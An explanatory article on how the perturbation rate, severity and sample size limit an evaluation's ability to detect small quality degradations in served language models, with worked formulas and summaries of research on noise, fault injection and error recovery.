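# Detecting small degradations in a deployed AI model: how the perturbation rate limits what an evaluation can see

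## What is a small degradation, and what is the perturbation rate?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Most people use one over the internet, by sending requests to a company that runs the model on its own machines. The company keeps changing this service by installing faster software, moving traffic between machines, compressing the model to save memory, and rewording the standing instructions that accompany each request. Any of these changes can unintentionally make the answers slightly worse. A slight loss is hard to see because a model that hasn't degraded also gets many things wrong.

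A small degradation is a fall in the average quality of a model's answers that is small compared with this ordinary variation. Companies look for degradations with evaluations, which are sets of test tasks with a way of scoring the answers. Whether an evaluation finds a fault depends partly on the number of tasks, how badly the fault hurts the requests it affects, and the perturbation rate, which is the fraction of requests that a fault or change affects.

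### How a provider serves a model

The core of a language model is its weights, a very large set of numbers that stay the same for every request after training. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Survey of LLM Inference Systems* (Pan and Li, 2025) describes how the model generates a response. The serving software runs the user's text through the weights to get a probability for every possible next token. It picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the response is complete.

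Picking the token is called sampling. The software usually draws at random, in proportion to the probabilities, because always taking the most likely token can produce unnatural text. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token. Even then, the same request can get different answers, though in theory it should not, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, trace the variation to rounding. On a computer, (a + b) + c can differ very slightly from a + (b + c), and these differences build up through the calculation. The response can therefore depend on the chip, the software and even the other requests in the same batch.

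A popular model runs as many copies on many machines. Anthropic serves its Claude models on three families of chip (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs), and each needs its own optimizations, according to the company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025). *RouteBalance* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for directing requests, in which a router selects the model and a separate load balancer selects the copy. The provider also puts standing instructions, called a system prompt, in front of the user's text, and the user normally does not see them.

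Two people who use "the same model" may thus get answers from different chips running different software. For this reason, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, test the served model instance rather than the weights alone. They describe an instance by its model family and version, numerical precision, sampling and serving settings, and interface behaviour. A fault in any of these can make the answers worse even if the weights don't change.

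### What an evaluation measures

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines four useful terms. A task is a single test with a defined input and a criterion for success. A trial is one attempt at a task, a grader is the logic that scores the attempt, and a suite is a collection of tasks. In the simplest case, the grader marks each trial as a pass or a fail, and the evaluation's result is the pass rate.

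Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a suite as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The pass rate on the suite is then an estimate of the model's average score over that whole population. The estimate may be off because the draw produced unusually easy or hard questions, or because the model was lucky or unlucky in its answers. Statisticians call the resulting scatter sampling noise. It can be large. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluation results, notes that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two different models.

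A regression evaluation tests whether a model or its serving system has become worse than a baseline, which is an earlier or trusted version. Anthropic uses the term more narrowly, for suites of tasks that the system already handles, with a pass rate near 100%. The results of such a suite have little noise, but the tasks are easy for the model, so it may still pass all of them despite a mild fault. Harder benchmarks are more likely to reveal a decline, but their results are noisier. For example, the unmodified models that Kübler and colleagues tested scored between 33% and 57%.

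### Perturbation rate, severity and score drop

Three numbers describe a degradation:

- The perturbation rate (ρ) is the share of requests that the fault affects.
- The severity (s) is how far the average score falls on the affected requests.
- The score drop (δ) is the fall in the average score over all requests.

The score drop follows from the other two. Suppose that on a healthy system the requests in the fault's path would average a score of a, and all other requests a score of b. The healthy average over everything is

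ρ × a + (1 − ρ) × b.

The fault lowers a to a − s and leaves b alone, which gives

ρ × (a − s) + (1 − ρ) × b.

Subtracting the faulty average from the healthy one cancels everything except one term:

**δ = ρ × s**

This derivation holds even if the affected requests are not typical. They may be harder or longer than the rest, or all in one language. But the baseline for s must be the score that *the same requests* would have got from the healthy system. If a fault mainly affects long documents, and the model does poorly on them anyway, comparing affected with unaffected requests makes the fault look worse than it is.

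Suppose a model passes 60% of tasks, and a fault lowers the pass rate by 30 points, to 30%, on the requests it affects. If the fault affects 0.8% of requests, the overall pass rate drops by 0.008 × 30 = 0.24 points, from 60% to 59.76%. If it affects 16% of requests, the overall pass rate drops by 0.16 × 30 = 4.8 points, to 55.2%.

Both rates come from an incident Anthropic reported, in which a routing fault in August 2025 sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers at first and 16% in the worst hour. The 30-point severity is an assumption, since the postmortem gives no figure for how much worse the misrouted answers were.

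The assumption makes only a small difference to the score drop at the lower rate. Even if every affected request failed, and those requests were about as hard as the rest, the severity would be 60 points and the score would drop by only 0.48 points. A low perturbation rate limits how far the average can fall, however destructive the fault. The harm can still be considerable. On a service with a million requests a day, a rate of 0.8% means 8,000 affected requests, and a severity of 30 points means 2,400 failures a day that the healthy model would have avoided.

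### Three shapes of the same drop

Because δ is a product, very different faults can produce the same value. In the illustrative figures below, each row gives a drop of 0.24 points.

| Shape of the change | Example | ρ | s | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few requests badly hurt | A router sends some requests to the wrong servers | 0.8% | 30 points | 0.24 points |
| Every request slightly hurt | A compressed copy replaces the original model | 100% | 0.24 points | 0.24 points |
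| A few tokens corrupted within many responses | A sampling bug now and then inserts a stray character | 24% | 1 point | 0.24 points |

Compression is the standard way to degrade a model slightly on every request. Providers store a model's numbers with fewer digits, a technique called quantization, to save memory and time. Kübler and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. They kept the weights at 16 bits and used 8 bits only for the attention calculation and the stored intermediate results it reuses. The pass rate fell by 0.79 points on about 25,000 test items. Every request went through the altered calculation, so ρ is 100% and s equals δ.

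"Slightly hurt" describes the average, but individual items moved in both directions. About 9% of items flipped, meaning that one version passed them and the other failed. The published totals imply that roughly 4.9% of items went from pass to fail and 4.1% from fail to pass. The degradation is the difference between these two rates, about 0.8 percentage points, which is much smaller than either.

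A change to a system prompt also applies to every request that uses the prompt. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming agent, to make responses shorter. Weeks of internal tests had found no regression, but one test in a broader set later showed a 3% drop, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

The per-step error rate (ε) is the chance that a fault corrupts any one token or step within a response. A small ε can still give a large ρ, because a response contains many tokens. If a fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of corrupting each token, independently, it affects about 24% of 275-token responses. The severity may still be low, because an answer with one stray character can be correct. One of the bugs in Anthropic's postmortem occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and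 the company observed that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

An average score cannot tell these shapes apart. A measured drop of 0.24 points fits all three rows of the table equally well, but users' experience differs greatly between them. When a fault badly damages a few requests, most users see nothing wrong while a few get a broken product. Wu and colleagues draw a related distinction between persistent and intermittent deviations. A service that usually runs a faithful copy of a model but occasionally switches to a badly altered one can look acceptable on average and still fail severely at those times. A perturbation rate therefore applies only to a stated period. In the 2025 incident, it rose twentyfold in under four weeks.

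### Telling a drop from noise

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and let 1,000 tosses stand for an evaluation of 1,000 tasks. The expected result is 600 heads, but only about two thirds of runs give between 585 and 615, and about 95% give between 570 and 630. Now suppose somebody may have swapped the coin for one that lands heads less often, and the only way to find out is to toss it.

The tester starts from the null hypothesis, the assumption that the coin is still the old one. Before tossing, the tester fixes a rule, such as raising the alarm at 574 heads or fewer. The old coin produces a count that low by chance in about 5% of runs. That percentage is the false-alarm rate (α), the chance that a test reports a degradation when there is none. Kübler and colleagues also use 5%, but note that the figure is only a convention.

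Power is the chance that the test detects a degradation of a given size when one is present. The fault with a perturbation rate of 16% corresponds to a coin that lands heads 55.2% of the time, and this coin sets off the alarm in about 92% of runs. The fault with a rate of 0.8% corresponds to a coin that lands heads 59.76% of the time, which sets off the alarm in about 7% of runs, hardly more often than the old coin does. A run with no alarm is therefore fair evidence against the larger fault but almost no evidence against the smaller one.

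The detection threshold lies between these two cases. It is the smallest perturbation rate that a given evaluation detects with a stated power, conventionally 80%. For 1,000 tosses and the 574-head rule, the coin has to drop 3.9 points, to about 56.1% heads. That takes a perturbation rate of about 13% if the severity is 30 points, or about 26% if it is 15 points. If the tester instead raised the alarm only at 560 heads or fewer, false alarms would be much rarer, but the test would miss more real swaps.

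The coin example is easier than a real evaluation in one respect, because the tester knows that the old coin gives exactly 60%. A company has to measure its baseline too, which adds noise. Kübler and colleagues observe that the problem is closer to comparing two coins. One further difference is that both versions of a model can attempt the same tasks.

### Changes that are not degradations

The null hypothesis in the coin example concerns the rate of heads, but a tester could choose a different one. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, a 2026 paper on monitoring models from outside, tests whether the model's parameters have changed at all. It also lists software versions, the choice of GPU, compiler optimizations and routing errors among the things that can alter outputs. Rejecting the hypothesis that nothing has changed doesn't show that the answers got worse. They may be as good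 as before, and Wu and colleagues note that a deviation can occasionally even improve the result of a task.

Experiments by Kübler and colleagues show that a model's results on individual items can change without the model degrading. They ran the unmodified Llama model a second time, then with other serving software, on a single GPU and on an older type of chip, none of which should affect quality. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of items flipped, but the overall pass rate moved by at most 0.14 points, well within the noise. With a different 8-bit version of the same model, 8.7% of items flipped, nearly as many as with the version that lost 0.79 points, but the pass rate did not fall.

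*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks on 189 commercial endpoints, the addresses to which customers send requests, over more than four months. The checks recorded the probabilities that each model gave to a single next token. The results suggest that undisclosed changes are pervasive, but do not establish how many of them made the answers worse.

Some degradations are deliberate. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code because long waits made the program look frozen. In its internal tests, the lower setting had shown slightly lower intelligence but much shorter delays on most tasks. Users preferred the better answers, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7, calling it the wrong tradeoff.

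## How many samples does it take to detect a given rate?

Having to measure the baseline makes a fault considerably harder to detect. For the fault that affects 16% of requests, 1,000 tosses of the coin gave a 92% chance of an alarm, but two runs of 1,000 tasks, one for each version, give about 71%. Miller provides a formula for the number of questions needed to compare two models, and its simplest case takes a few steps to derive.

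### The sample-size formula

Suppose each task scores 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If the pass rate is p, the variance of a single score (its average squared distance from the mean) is p(1 − p), which is 0.24 at a pass rate of 60%. Averaging over n independent tasks divides the variance by n, and subtracting one run's pass rate from the other's adds the two variances. The measured difference therefore has a standard error, or typical distance from the true difference, of

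SE = √(2p(1 − p) / n).

Both runs have the same p in this formula, which is accurate enough when the drop is small.

With hundreds of tasks, the measured difference closely follows a bell curve, the normal distribution. If the model hasn't changed, the curve centres on zero. The tester raises the alarm when the measured drop exceeds z_α standard errors, and chooses z_α so that a healthy model crosses this line with probability α. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, z_α is 1.645. If the model has degraded, the curve centres on δ instead. To cross the line 80% of the time, its centre has to lie another 0.842 standard errors beyond the line, and this second distance is z_power. The smallest drop that the test reliably finds is then

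δ = (z_α + z_power) × SE.

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives the number of tasks in each run:

**n ≈ (z_α + z_power)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ²**

The first factor is (1.645 + 0.842)², or about 6.18. In the running example, finding the 4.8-point drop at a perturbation rate of 16% takes 6.18 × 0.48 / 0.048², or about 1,300 tasks per run. Finding the 0.24-point drop at a rate of 0.8% takes about 515,000.

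Since δ = ρ × s, the formula also reads

**n ≈ (z_α + z_power)² × 2p(1 − p) / (ρ² × s²).**

The number of tasks needed to detect a fault grows with 1/ρ², where ρ is the perturbation rate. A fault that is 20 times rarer takes 400 times as many tasks to detect, because the drop in score shrinks in proportion to ρ, while the noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of tasks. Similarly, a fault half as harmful takes four times as many tasks. These figures assume that the fault affects the evaluation's requests as often as it affects users' requests.

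Miller's version is two-sided, so it also raises an alarm if the new model is better. That replaces 1.645 with 1.96 and increases the required number of tasks by 27%. A company that only wants to know whether its model got worse can use the one-sided test, as long as it makes that choice before seeing the results. In a worked example, Miller needs only 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference, because the example assumes that the answers add no noise of their own and that the two models do poorly on many of the same questions. For two independent pass/fail runs with a 60% pass rate, the same two-sided test needs about 4,200 tasks per run.

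### Detection thresholds for evaluations of different sizes

Solving the formula for ρ gives the detection threshold. The table assumes a healthy pass rate of 60% and a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. A severity of 60 points means that every affected request fails.

| Tasks per run | Smallest detectable drop | Threshold at s = 15 points | Threshold at s = 30 points | Threshold at s = 60 points |
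|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24 points | none | 81% | 41% |
| 500 | 7.7 points | 51% | 26% | 13% |
| 5,000 | 2.4 points | 16% | 8.1% | 4.1% |
| 50,000 | 0.77 points | 5.1% | 2.6% | 1.3% |

A 50-task evaluation misses a fault that lowers scores by 15 points, even if the fault affects every request. Making the evaluation 100 times larger reduces the lowest rate it can detect by only a factor of 10. None of these sizes can detect a fault that affects 0.8% of requests, even if every affected response fails.

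The table is for independent tasks, but tasks in real benchmarks are often correlated. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage tends to miss several questions at once. When Miller accounted for this in results from Anthropic models, the standard error was about three times as large. Because the standard error falls with the square root of the number of questions, the benchmark was only about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions.

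The bell curve, which rests on the central limit theorem (CLT), is a poor approximation for the smallest evaluations. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small evaluations with known true pass rates. With 100 questions, 95% bell-curve intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. In small samples, intervals for the difference between two independent models also contained the true difference much less often than they should have.

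The usual formula for the standard error is least reliable when the pass rate is near 0% or 100%, as it is in many regression suites. If a model passes 50 out of 50 tasks, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as though the true pass rate were known exactly. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, which uses a different formula for a single pass rate, or a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating all pass rates as equally likely and updates on the results. Both performed well in their simulations of a single model and require very little computation.

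### Searching for a distinctive error

The 1/ρ² law applies beyond pass rates. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) studies how many test questions an auditor must try to detect whether part of a benchmark leaked into a model's training data. This is statistically the same problem, because an unknown share of items behaves differently from the rest. The paper's formula, applied to the running example at ρ = 0.8%, gives about 258,000 tasks if the baseline is known exactly. If the baseline is instead measured on an equally large sample, the requirement doubles to the 515,000 above.

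Shihab and colleagues also show that no test can improve on the 1/ρ² law as long as the outcomes that affected items produce also occur often enough among unaffected ones. Task failures meet this condition because a healthy model already fails 40% of the time. If the degradation instead produces a distinctive error that the healthy model almost never makes, the condition isn't met, and seeing that error once can be enough to detect the degradation.

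Suppose a fault puts a Thai character into the answer to an English question, and the healthy model never does this. Let ρ be the share of responses that show the error. The chance that one response is clean is 1 − ρ, and the chance that n independent responses are all clean is (1 − ρ)ⁿ. To see at least one error with 95% probability, the tester needs

(1 − ρ)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − ρ) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small ρ, ln(1 − ρ) is close to −ρ, so

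**n ≈ 3/ρ.**

By the rule of three, a 95% chance of detecting a rate ρ of 0.8% requires 375 responses, compared with more than a million attempts in the two pass-rate runs together. About 200 responses are enough for the 80% chance used elsewhere. The required number grows only in proportion to 1/ρ because there is no background noise.

Conversely, if n responses contain no error, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Medical researchers use this rule for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of treatments, warns that seeing no events doesn't prove a treatment harmless. It advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked and how many patients they followed. Thoroughness also matters when testing language models, since a script that searches for Thai characters won't detect a wrong date.

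*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to tests designed to provoke harmful outputs. If a model produces harmful outputs on 0.1% of prompts, the 313-prompt benchmark StrongREJECT will miss the problem 73% of the time. Reducing that miss rate to 5% takes nearly 3,000 prompts, and the largest suite in the review had 2,100. Finding no harmful outputs on 520 prompts shows only that the rate is probably below 0.57%.

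### A background rate brings back the square

Few errors are perfectly distinctive. Suppose the error also appears in 5% of the healthy model's responses, and in every response that the fault affects. With ρ = 0.8%, the overall rate rises from 5% to 5.76%, because 5% of the affected responses would have shown the error anyway. The tester is again comparing two rates. If b is the background rate and the tester knows it exactly, the required number of responses is

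n ≈ (z_α + z_power)² × b / ((1 − b) × ρ²).

That is roughly 5,000 responses at ρ = 0.8%. If the tester also has to measure the background with a run of equal size, each run needs about 10,000. Halving ρ now quadruples the number of responses needed. The total is still far below 515,000, because healthy responses contain the error much less often than they fail the task, and because the fault raises the error's frequency on affected requests by 95 percentage points instead of 30.

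With 375 responses and a 5% false-alarm rate, one sighting of the error counts as proof only if the background rate is below about 1 in 7,300. If the background rate is 1 in 1,000, a healthy model will show the error at least once in 31% of such runs. The tester can then require a second sighting, and an exact calculation shows that about 330 responses give 80% power with this rule. A background rate well below ρ therefore has little effect on the number of responses needed, which returns to scaling as 1/ρ² only as the background rate approaches and passes ρ.

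The formula with b would have given about 97 responses in this last case, less than a third of the number needed, because it uses a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when the tester expects only a handful of events. Shihab and colleagues had the same problem in their experiments. Their formula gave small sample sizes for nine combinations of model and data, and all nine sizes proved unreliable. They got reliable sizes by first simulating the actual test on trial data.

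### Why repeating each task removes only part of the noise

A company with 500 tasks might hope to get the precision of 5,000 by running each task ten times. Miller's formula shows when this works. It splits the variance of a score between the two sources of sampling noise, the draw of questions and the luck of the answers. With n tasks and K attempts at each, the variance of the average score is

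(question variance + answer variance / K) / n.

Adding tasks reduces the error from both question variance and answer variance, but adding attempts per task reduces only the error from answer variance. At a pass rate of 60%, the two variances add up to 0.24, split in a way that depends on the tasks. If the model always passes 60% of the tasks and always fails the rest, there is no answer variance, and repeating tasks doesn't help. If it has a 60% chance of passing every task, there is no question variance, and ten attempts at each of 500 tasks give the same precision as one attempt at each of 5,000.

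*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured the split on one benchmark, where it lies much nearer the first extreme. The study gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode, with five attempts at each problem under each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the error bars by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. If the median split held in the running example, unlimited repetition would reduce the 1,300 tasks to about 960 and the 515,000 to about 384,000.

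When they also treated the 495 attempts under one prompt as 495 separate problems, the error bars were about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems. But the study covers one benchmark at a temperature of 0.3, and Zhou and colleagues expect repetition to help more at higher temperatures or with more problems of medium difficulty. Miller gives a hypothetical example in which difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial. Answer variance is then two thirds of the total, and making four attempts per question instead of one halves the total variance.

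Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove answer variance, even though it may take less compute, because it changes the behaviour under test and may only turn answer variance into question variance. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, observed this shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Answer variance dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and question variance at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

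When both versions attempt the same tasks and the analyst compares them task by task, much of the question noise cancels. Wang finds that answer noise is usually the larger part of what remains, so repeating each task becomes worthwhile, though the inverse-square law still applies. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran AI programming agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration, and the scores still varied with the temperature set to 0.

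Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median noise level, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 runs of each agent and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. By the same calculation, the running example's 4.8-point drop takes 2 runs and the 0.24-point drop takes more than 600. These figures account only for the noise between runs on the same 500 tasks, so they don't show whether a difference would carry over to other tasks.

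### Noise from graders, prompts and machines

When another language model grades the answers, the grader adds noise. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of the same 95 tool-use tasks, graded this way, with scores from 57.9% to 76.8% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If each result had been independent, with the average pass rate as its probability of success, the standard deviation would have been about 4.7 points, so reusing the same tasks did not make the score more stable. The grader may not be the main source of noise. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), variation in the responses of three models contributed 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as repeated grading did, so in that case generating new responses is a better use of the budget than regrading old ones.

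The choice of grading model can matter much more than how many times it grades. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measures how much test items, prompt wordings, graders and repeats each contribute to the variance of the average score. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with an answer key, the items accounted for about 80% of that variance. On the safety benchmark AILuminate, where three models acted as graders, disagreement between graders accounted for 73%.

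Adding tasks doesn't reduce the noise from choosing one grader or one prompt. In a regression evaluation, the tester can use the same grader and prompt in both runs, so that a constant bias cancels in the difference between the scores. If the grader changes between runs, the resulting shift in scores will look like a change in the model.

The same goes for the machines an agent works on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. That is larger than the 4.8-point drop from a fault affecting 16% of requests. With 515,000 tasks, an evaluator would measure such a shift very precisely but still attribute it to the wrong cause.

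### What it means when the test finds nothing

Suppose a baseline model scores 60% on an evaluation of 500 tasks and the deployed model scores 59%. The standard error of the difference is 3.1 points, so the 1-point drop is well within the noise. The deployed model may still have degraded, but with 95% confidence the true drop is below 1 + 1.645 × 3.1, or about 6.1 points. At a severity of 30 points, this rules out perturbation rates above about 20%, but a rate of 16% is still possible.

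As with the coin, a run with no alarm is stronger evidence against the larger fault than against the smaller one. With 500 tasks per run, the test raises an alarm 46% of the time for the 16% fault and about 6% of the time for the 0.8% fault, compared with 5% for a healthy model. Someone who gave the 16% fault a 50% probability beforehand should therefore lower it to about 36% after a run with no alarm. For the 0.8% fault, the same calculation lowers the probability from 50% to only 49.8%. With 5,000 tasks per run, a run with no alarm nearly rules out the 16% fault but is still almost no evidence against the 0.8% fault.

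Researchers don't always report the smallest effect their study could reliably detect, but *Memory Canonicalization* (2026) does. This pilot study examined what happens when one AI model takes over another's stored memories. A comparison on 172 items gave a difference of 0.009, which could easily be chance. The study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.033 or larger, and it would have needed 10 to 15 times as many items to detect one of 0.009. The paper therefore concludes that the data can't distinguish between no effect and an effect too small to detect.

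Reading such a result as "no effect" can be a mistake. An earlier version of *JudgeSense* (2026), which measures how much prompt wording affects models used as graders, tested three graders from one company and reported no effect on judgements of factual accuracy. With 24 graders, the pooled effect was almost three times what the study treats as practically meaningful.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends reporting the smallest difference that an experiment had adequate power to detect, and stating that the experiment could not reliably tell smaller ones from noise. With 500 tasks per run, that difference is a drop of 7.7 points. An evaluation of this size raises an alarm only if the measured drop exceeds 5.1 points, so if the true drop is 0.24 points, any alarm will overstate it at least twentyfold.

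## How does a fault in a few tokens or steps change the result of a whole task?

The sample sizes above are for a given perturbation rate. But when a fault corrupts individual tokens, that rate depends on the length of the response, so the same fault can go unnoticed in short answers and ruin most long tasks.

### From one step to a whole task

Let ε be the per-step error rate, as before, and L the number of steps in a task. A step can be a token or something larger, such as a line of working. Some corrupted steps do no lasting harm, either because the model corrects the mistake or because nothing later depends on it. Call the chance of such a recovery r. Each step then does lasting damage with probability ε(1 − r). If the steps are independent, the task escapes damage with probability (1 − ε(1 − r))ᴸ, so the fault ruins it with probability

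**1 − (1 − ε(1 − r))ᴸ.**

The table applies this to a fault that corrupts one token in 10,000 (ε = 0.0001). A ruined task lowers the score only if the healthy model would have passed it, so at a healthy pass rate of 60% the score drop is 0.6 times the share of ruined tasks. The last two columns give the number of tasks per run needed to detect this drop, with the same false-alarm rate and power as before.

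| Tokens per task | Ruined, no recovery | Ruined, 95% recovery | Tasks per run, no recovery | Tasks per run, 95% recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.05% | 83,000 | 33 million |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.5% | 910 | 331,000 |
| 20,000 | 86% | 9.5% | under 20 | 910 |

A short test can therefore miss a fault that long tasks reveal. With 1,000 tasks per run, an evaluation of 100-token answers raises an alarm in only about 8.5% of runs, even if the model never recovers. An evaluation of 20,000-token tasks raises one in about 83% of runs, even if the model recovers 95% of the time.

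Recovery lowers the severity from 60 points to about 6.6, but it doesn't change the perturbation rate. The fault still occurs in 86% of the 20,000-token tasks. A pass-or-fail score is therefore a poor measure of how many responses contain errors.

As long as the share of ruined tasks is small, it grows in proportion to the task length L, so the number of tasks needed falls in proportion to 1/L². Each longer task uses more tokens, but the test uses fewer in total. If the model never recovers from a fault, the test takes 8.3 million tokens per run with 100-token answers and about 910,000 with 1,000-token answers.

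This comparison assumes a healthy pass rate of 60% at every length, but longer tasks are usually harder. If the healthy model's failures build up according to the same formula, detecting a small fault takes the fewest tasks at the length where the healthy model passes about 20% of them. At greater lengths, the healthy model passes too few tasks for the fault to cause many additional failures.

### How often models recover

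In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) measured recovery by putting errors into worked solutions to school maths problems. They asked 13 models to complete a partial solution to a problem, once with the solution intact and once with one of five changes made to it.

| Change to the partial solution | Average loss of accuracy | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong result in one equation | 18.0 points | 58 points (Ministral 3B) |
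| A result in a different unit | 8.6 points | 33 points (Ministral 3B) |
| A false equation attributed to the problem's author | 2.8 points | 17 points (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Missing steps | 2.2 points | 15 points (Ministral 3B) |
| Irrelevant extra text | 0.4 points | 6 points (Ministral 3B) |

Average accuracy was 96.4% with correct working and 78.4% after a wrong equation, which implies a recovery rate of about 81%. At that rate, the fault in the first table would ruin nearly a third of 20,000-token tasks. But the effect varied widely by model. Ministral 3B fell from 80% to 22%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash lost no accuracy. A wrong equation is also likely to do more harm than a stray character. The solutions had only 3 to 10 steps, so the recovery rate could be quite different for a mistake early in a long task.

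The results for units are less reliable because many questions didn't specify a unit for the answer. The paper's abstract reports a loss of 20–30% even for the largest models, but its detailed results show losses of 2 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 8 points for GPT 5.2.

Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before answering, can recover from much more. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), von Recum, Girrbach and Akata interrupted nine reasoning models partway through their own correct reasoning. They inserted wrong steps, random characters or unrelated text, among other changes, and let each model continue eight times. Most models recovered almost completely. Recovery was worse when the change came early, and the smallest model did worst. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy after five wrong steps with some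 reasoning in between.

Recovery in ordinary use is probably lower. The researchers kept only problems that all nine models had already solved. Their main measure also counted a problem as a success if at least five of the eight continuations were correct, so a fall from eight correct answers to five would not change the score.

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports that reasoning models often reach the right answer after an injected error, even when the written reasoning remains corrupted. A grader that checks only the answer will miss such an error. Anthropic has likewise observed that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

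Other experiments found very little recovery. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) tested models on arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps. Average accuracy was about 43 points lower on the longest procedures than on the shortest, and models rarely corrected a wrong result within the same response. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), four open models fixed fewer than 40% of their errors even when the researchers showed them where the error was. A recovery rate measured on one model and one kind of task is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another, and a tester who needs it has to measure it by injecting faults at a known rate.

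### Faults inside the computation

A wrong equation in the text is only a stand-in for a serving fault, which may alter numbers inside the model. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) injected such faults into three open models running 13 benchmarks. In each trial they flipped one bit (binary digit) in a stored weight or an intermediate result. Every response contained a fault, so the perturbation rate was 100% and the score drop equalled the severity.

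The largest loss, averaged over the three models, was 4.25 points on multiple-choice benchmarks and 5.01 points on maths and coding benchmarks. Most faults caused smaller losses. When the flip hit an intermediate result at a random point after the first token, scores on the four maths and coding benchmarks fell by only 0.25 to 1.25 points.

The effect of a fault depended heavily on when it occurred. In the multiple-choice tests, the first token determined the answer, so later flips had almost no effect. Such a benchmark can't detect a fault that occurs only later in a response, however many questions it has. In longer answers, models recovered less often from early faults than from late ones. Huang and colleagues also injected 100 faults at every fourth token of one maths solution, from the 4th to the 64th. Accuracy stayed near 100% at most positions but fell by up to 10% at two, which may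 be where the model wrote a number that the rest of the calculation used.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites related evidence that about 9% of the tokens in natural text are "key". A model's task performance correlates closely with how well it predicts those tokens, and hardly at all with how well it predicts the rest. If only corrupted key tokens did damage, r would be about 91% even for a model that never corrected a mistake.

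Some flips made the DeepSeek model switch from English to Chinese. A search for Chinese characters could find this error.

Real hardware faults may do more damage than single-bit flips. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the circuits of a production-class GPU and found that most of the bit-flip errors changed more than one bit. When Huang and colleagues flipped two bits in the same weight instead of one, the average score of Microsoft's Phi model fell from 63.97 to 61.92.

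### When errors are not independent

The formula assumes that faults occur independently at each step, but they may come in bursts. Suppose the fault still corrupts one token in 10,000 on average, but in runs of 50 consecutive tokens. It then affects only about 4% of 20,000-token tasks instead of 86%. The perturbation rate is therefore lower, but the severity is higher because a model is less likely to recover from 50 bad tokens than from one.

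Mistakes can also cause further mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total as words came up. The researchers replaced some of a model's earlier answers with wrong ones. Models got later steps wrong more often when they inserted more errors, even though a step counted as correct if the model added the right number to a wrong total. Larger models had the same problem, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not.

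In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) found a similar pattern in agents, which are models that carry out a task by running programs and reading the results. They ran ten open models on 396 tasks that would take a person from a few minutes to more than two hours. Reliability fell more than proportionally as the tasks became more complex. They had expected this because errors at different steps of a run tend to occur together.

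The effect of task length also depended on the kind of work. From the shortest to the longest tasks, the average partial-credit score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Tasks that take people longer are therefore not always a more sensitive test.

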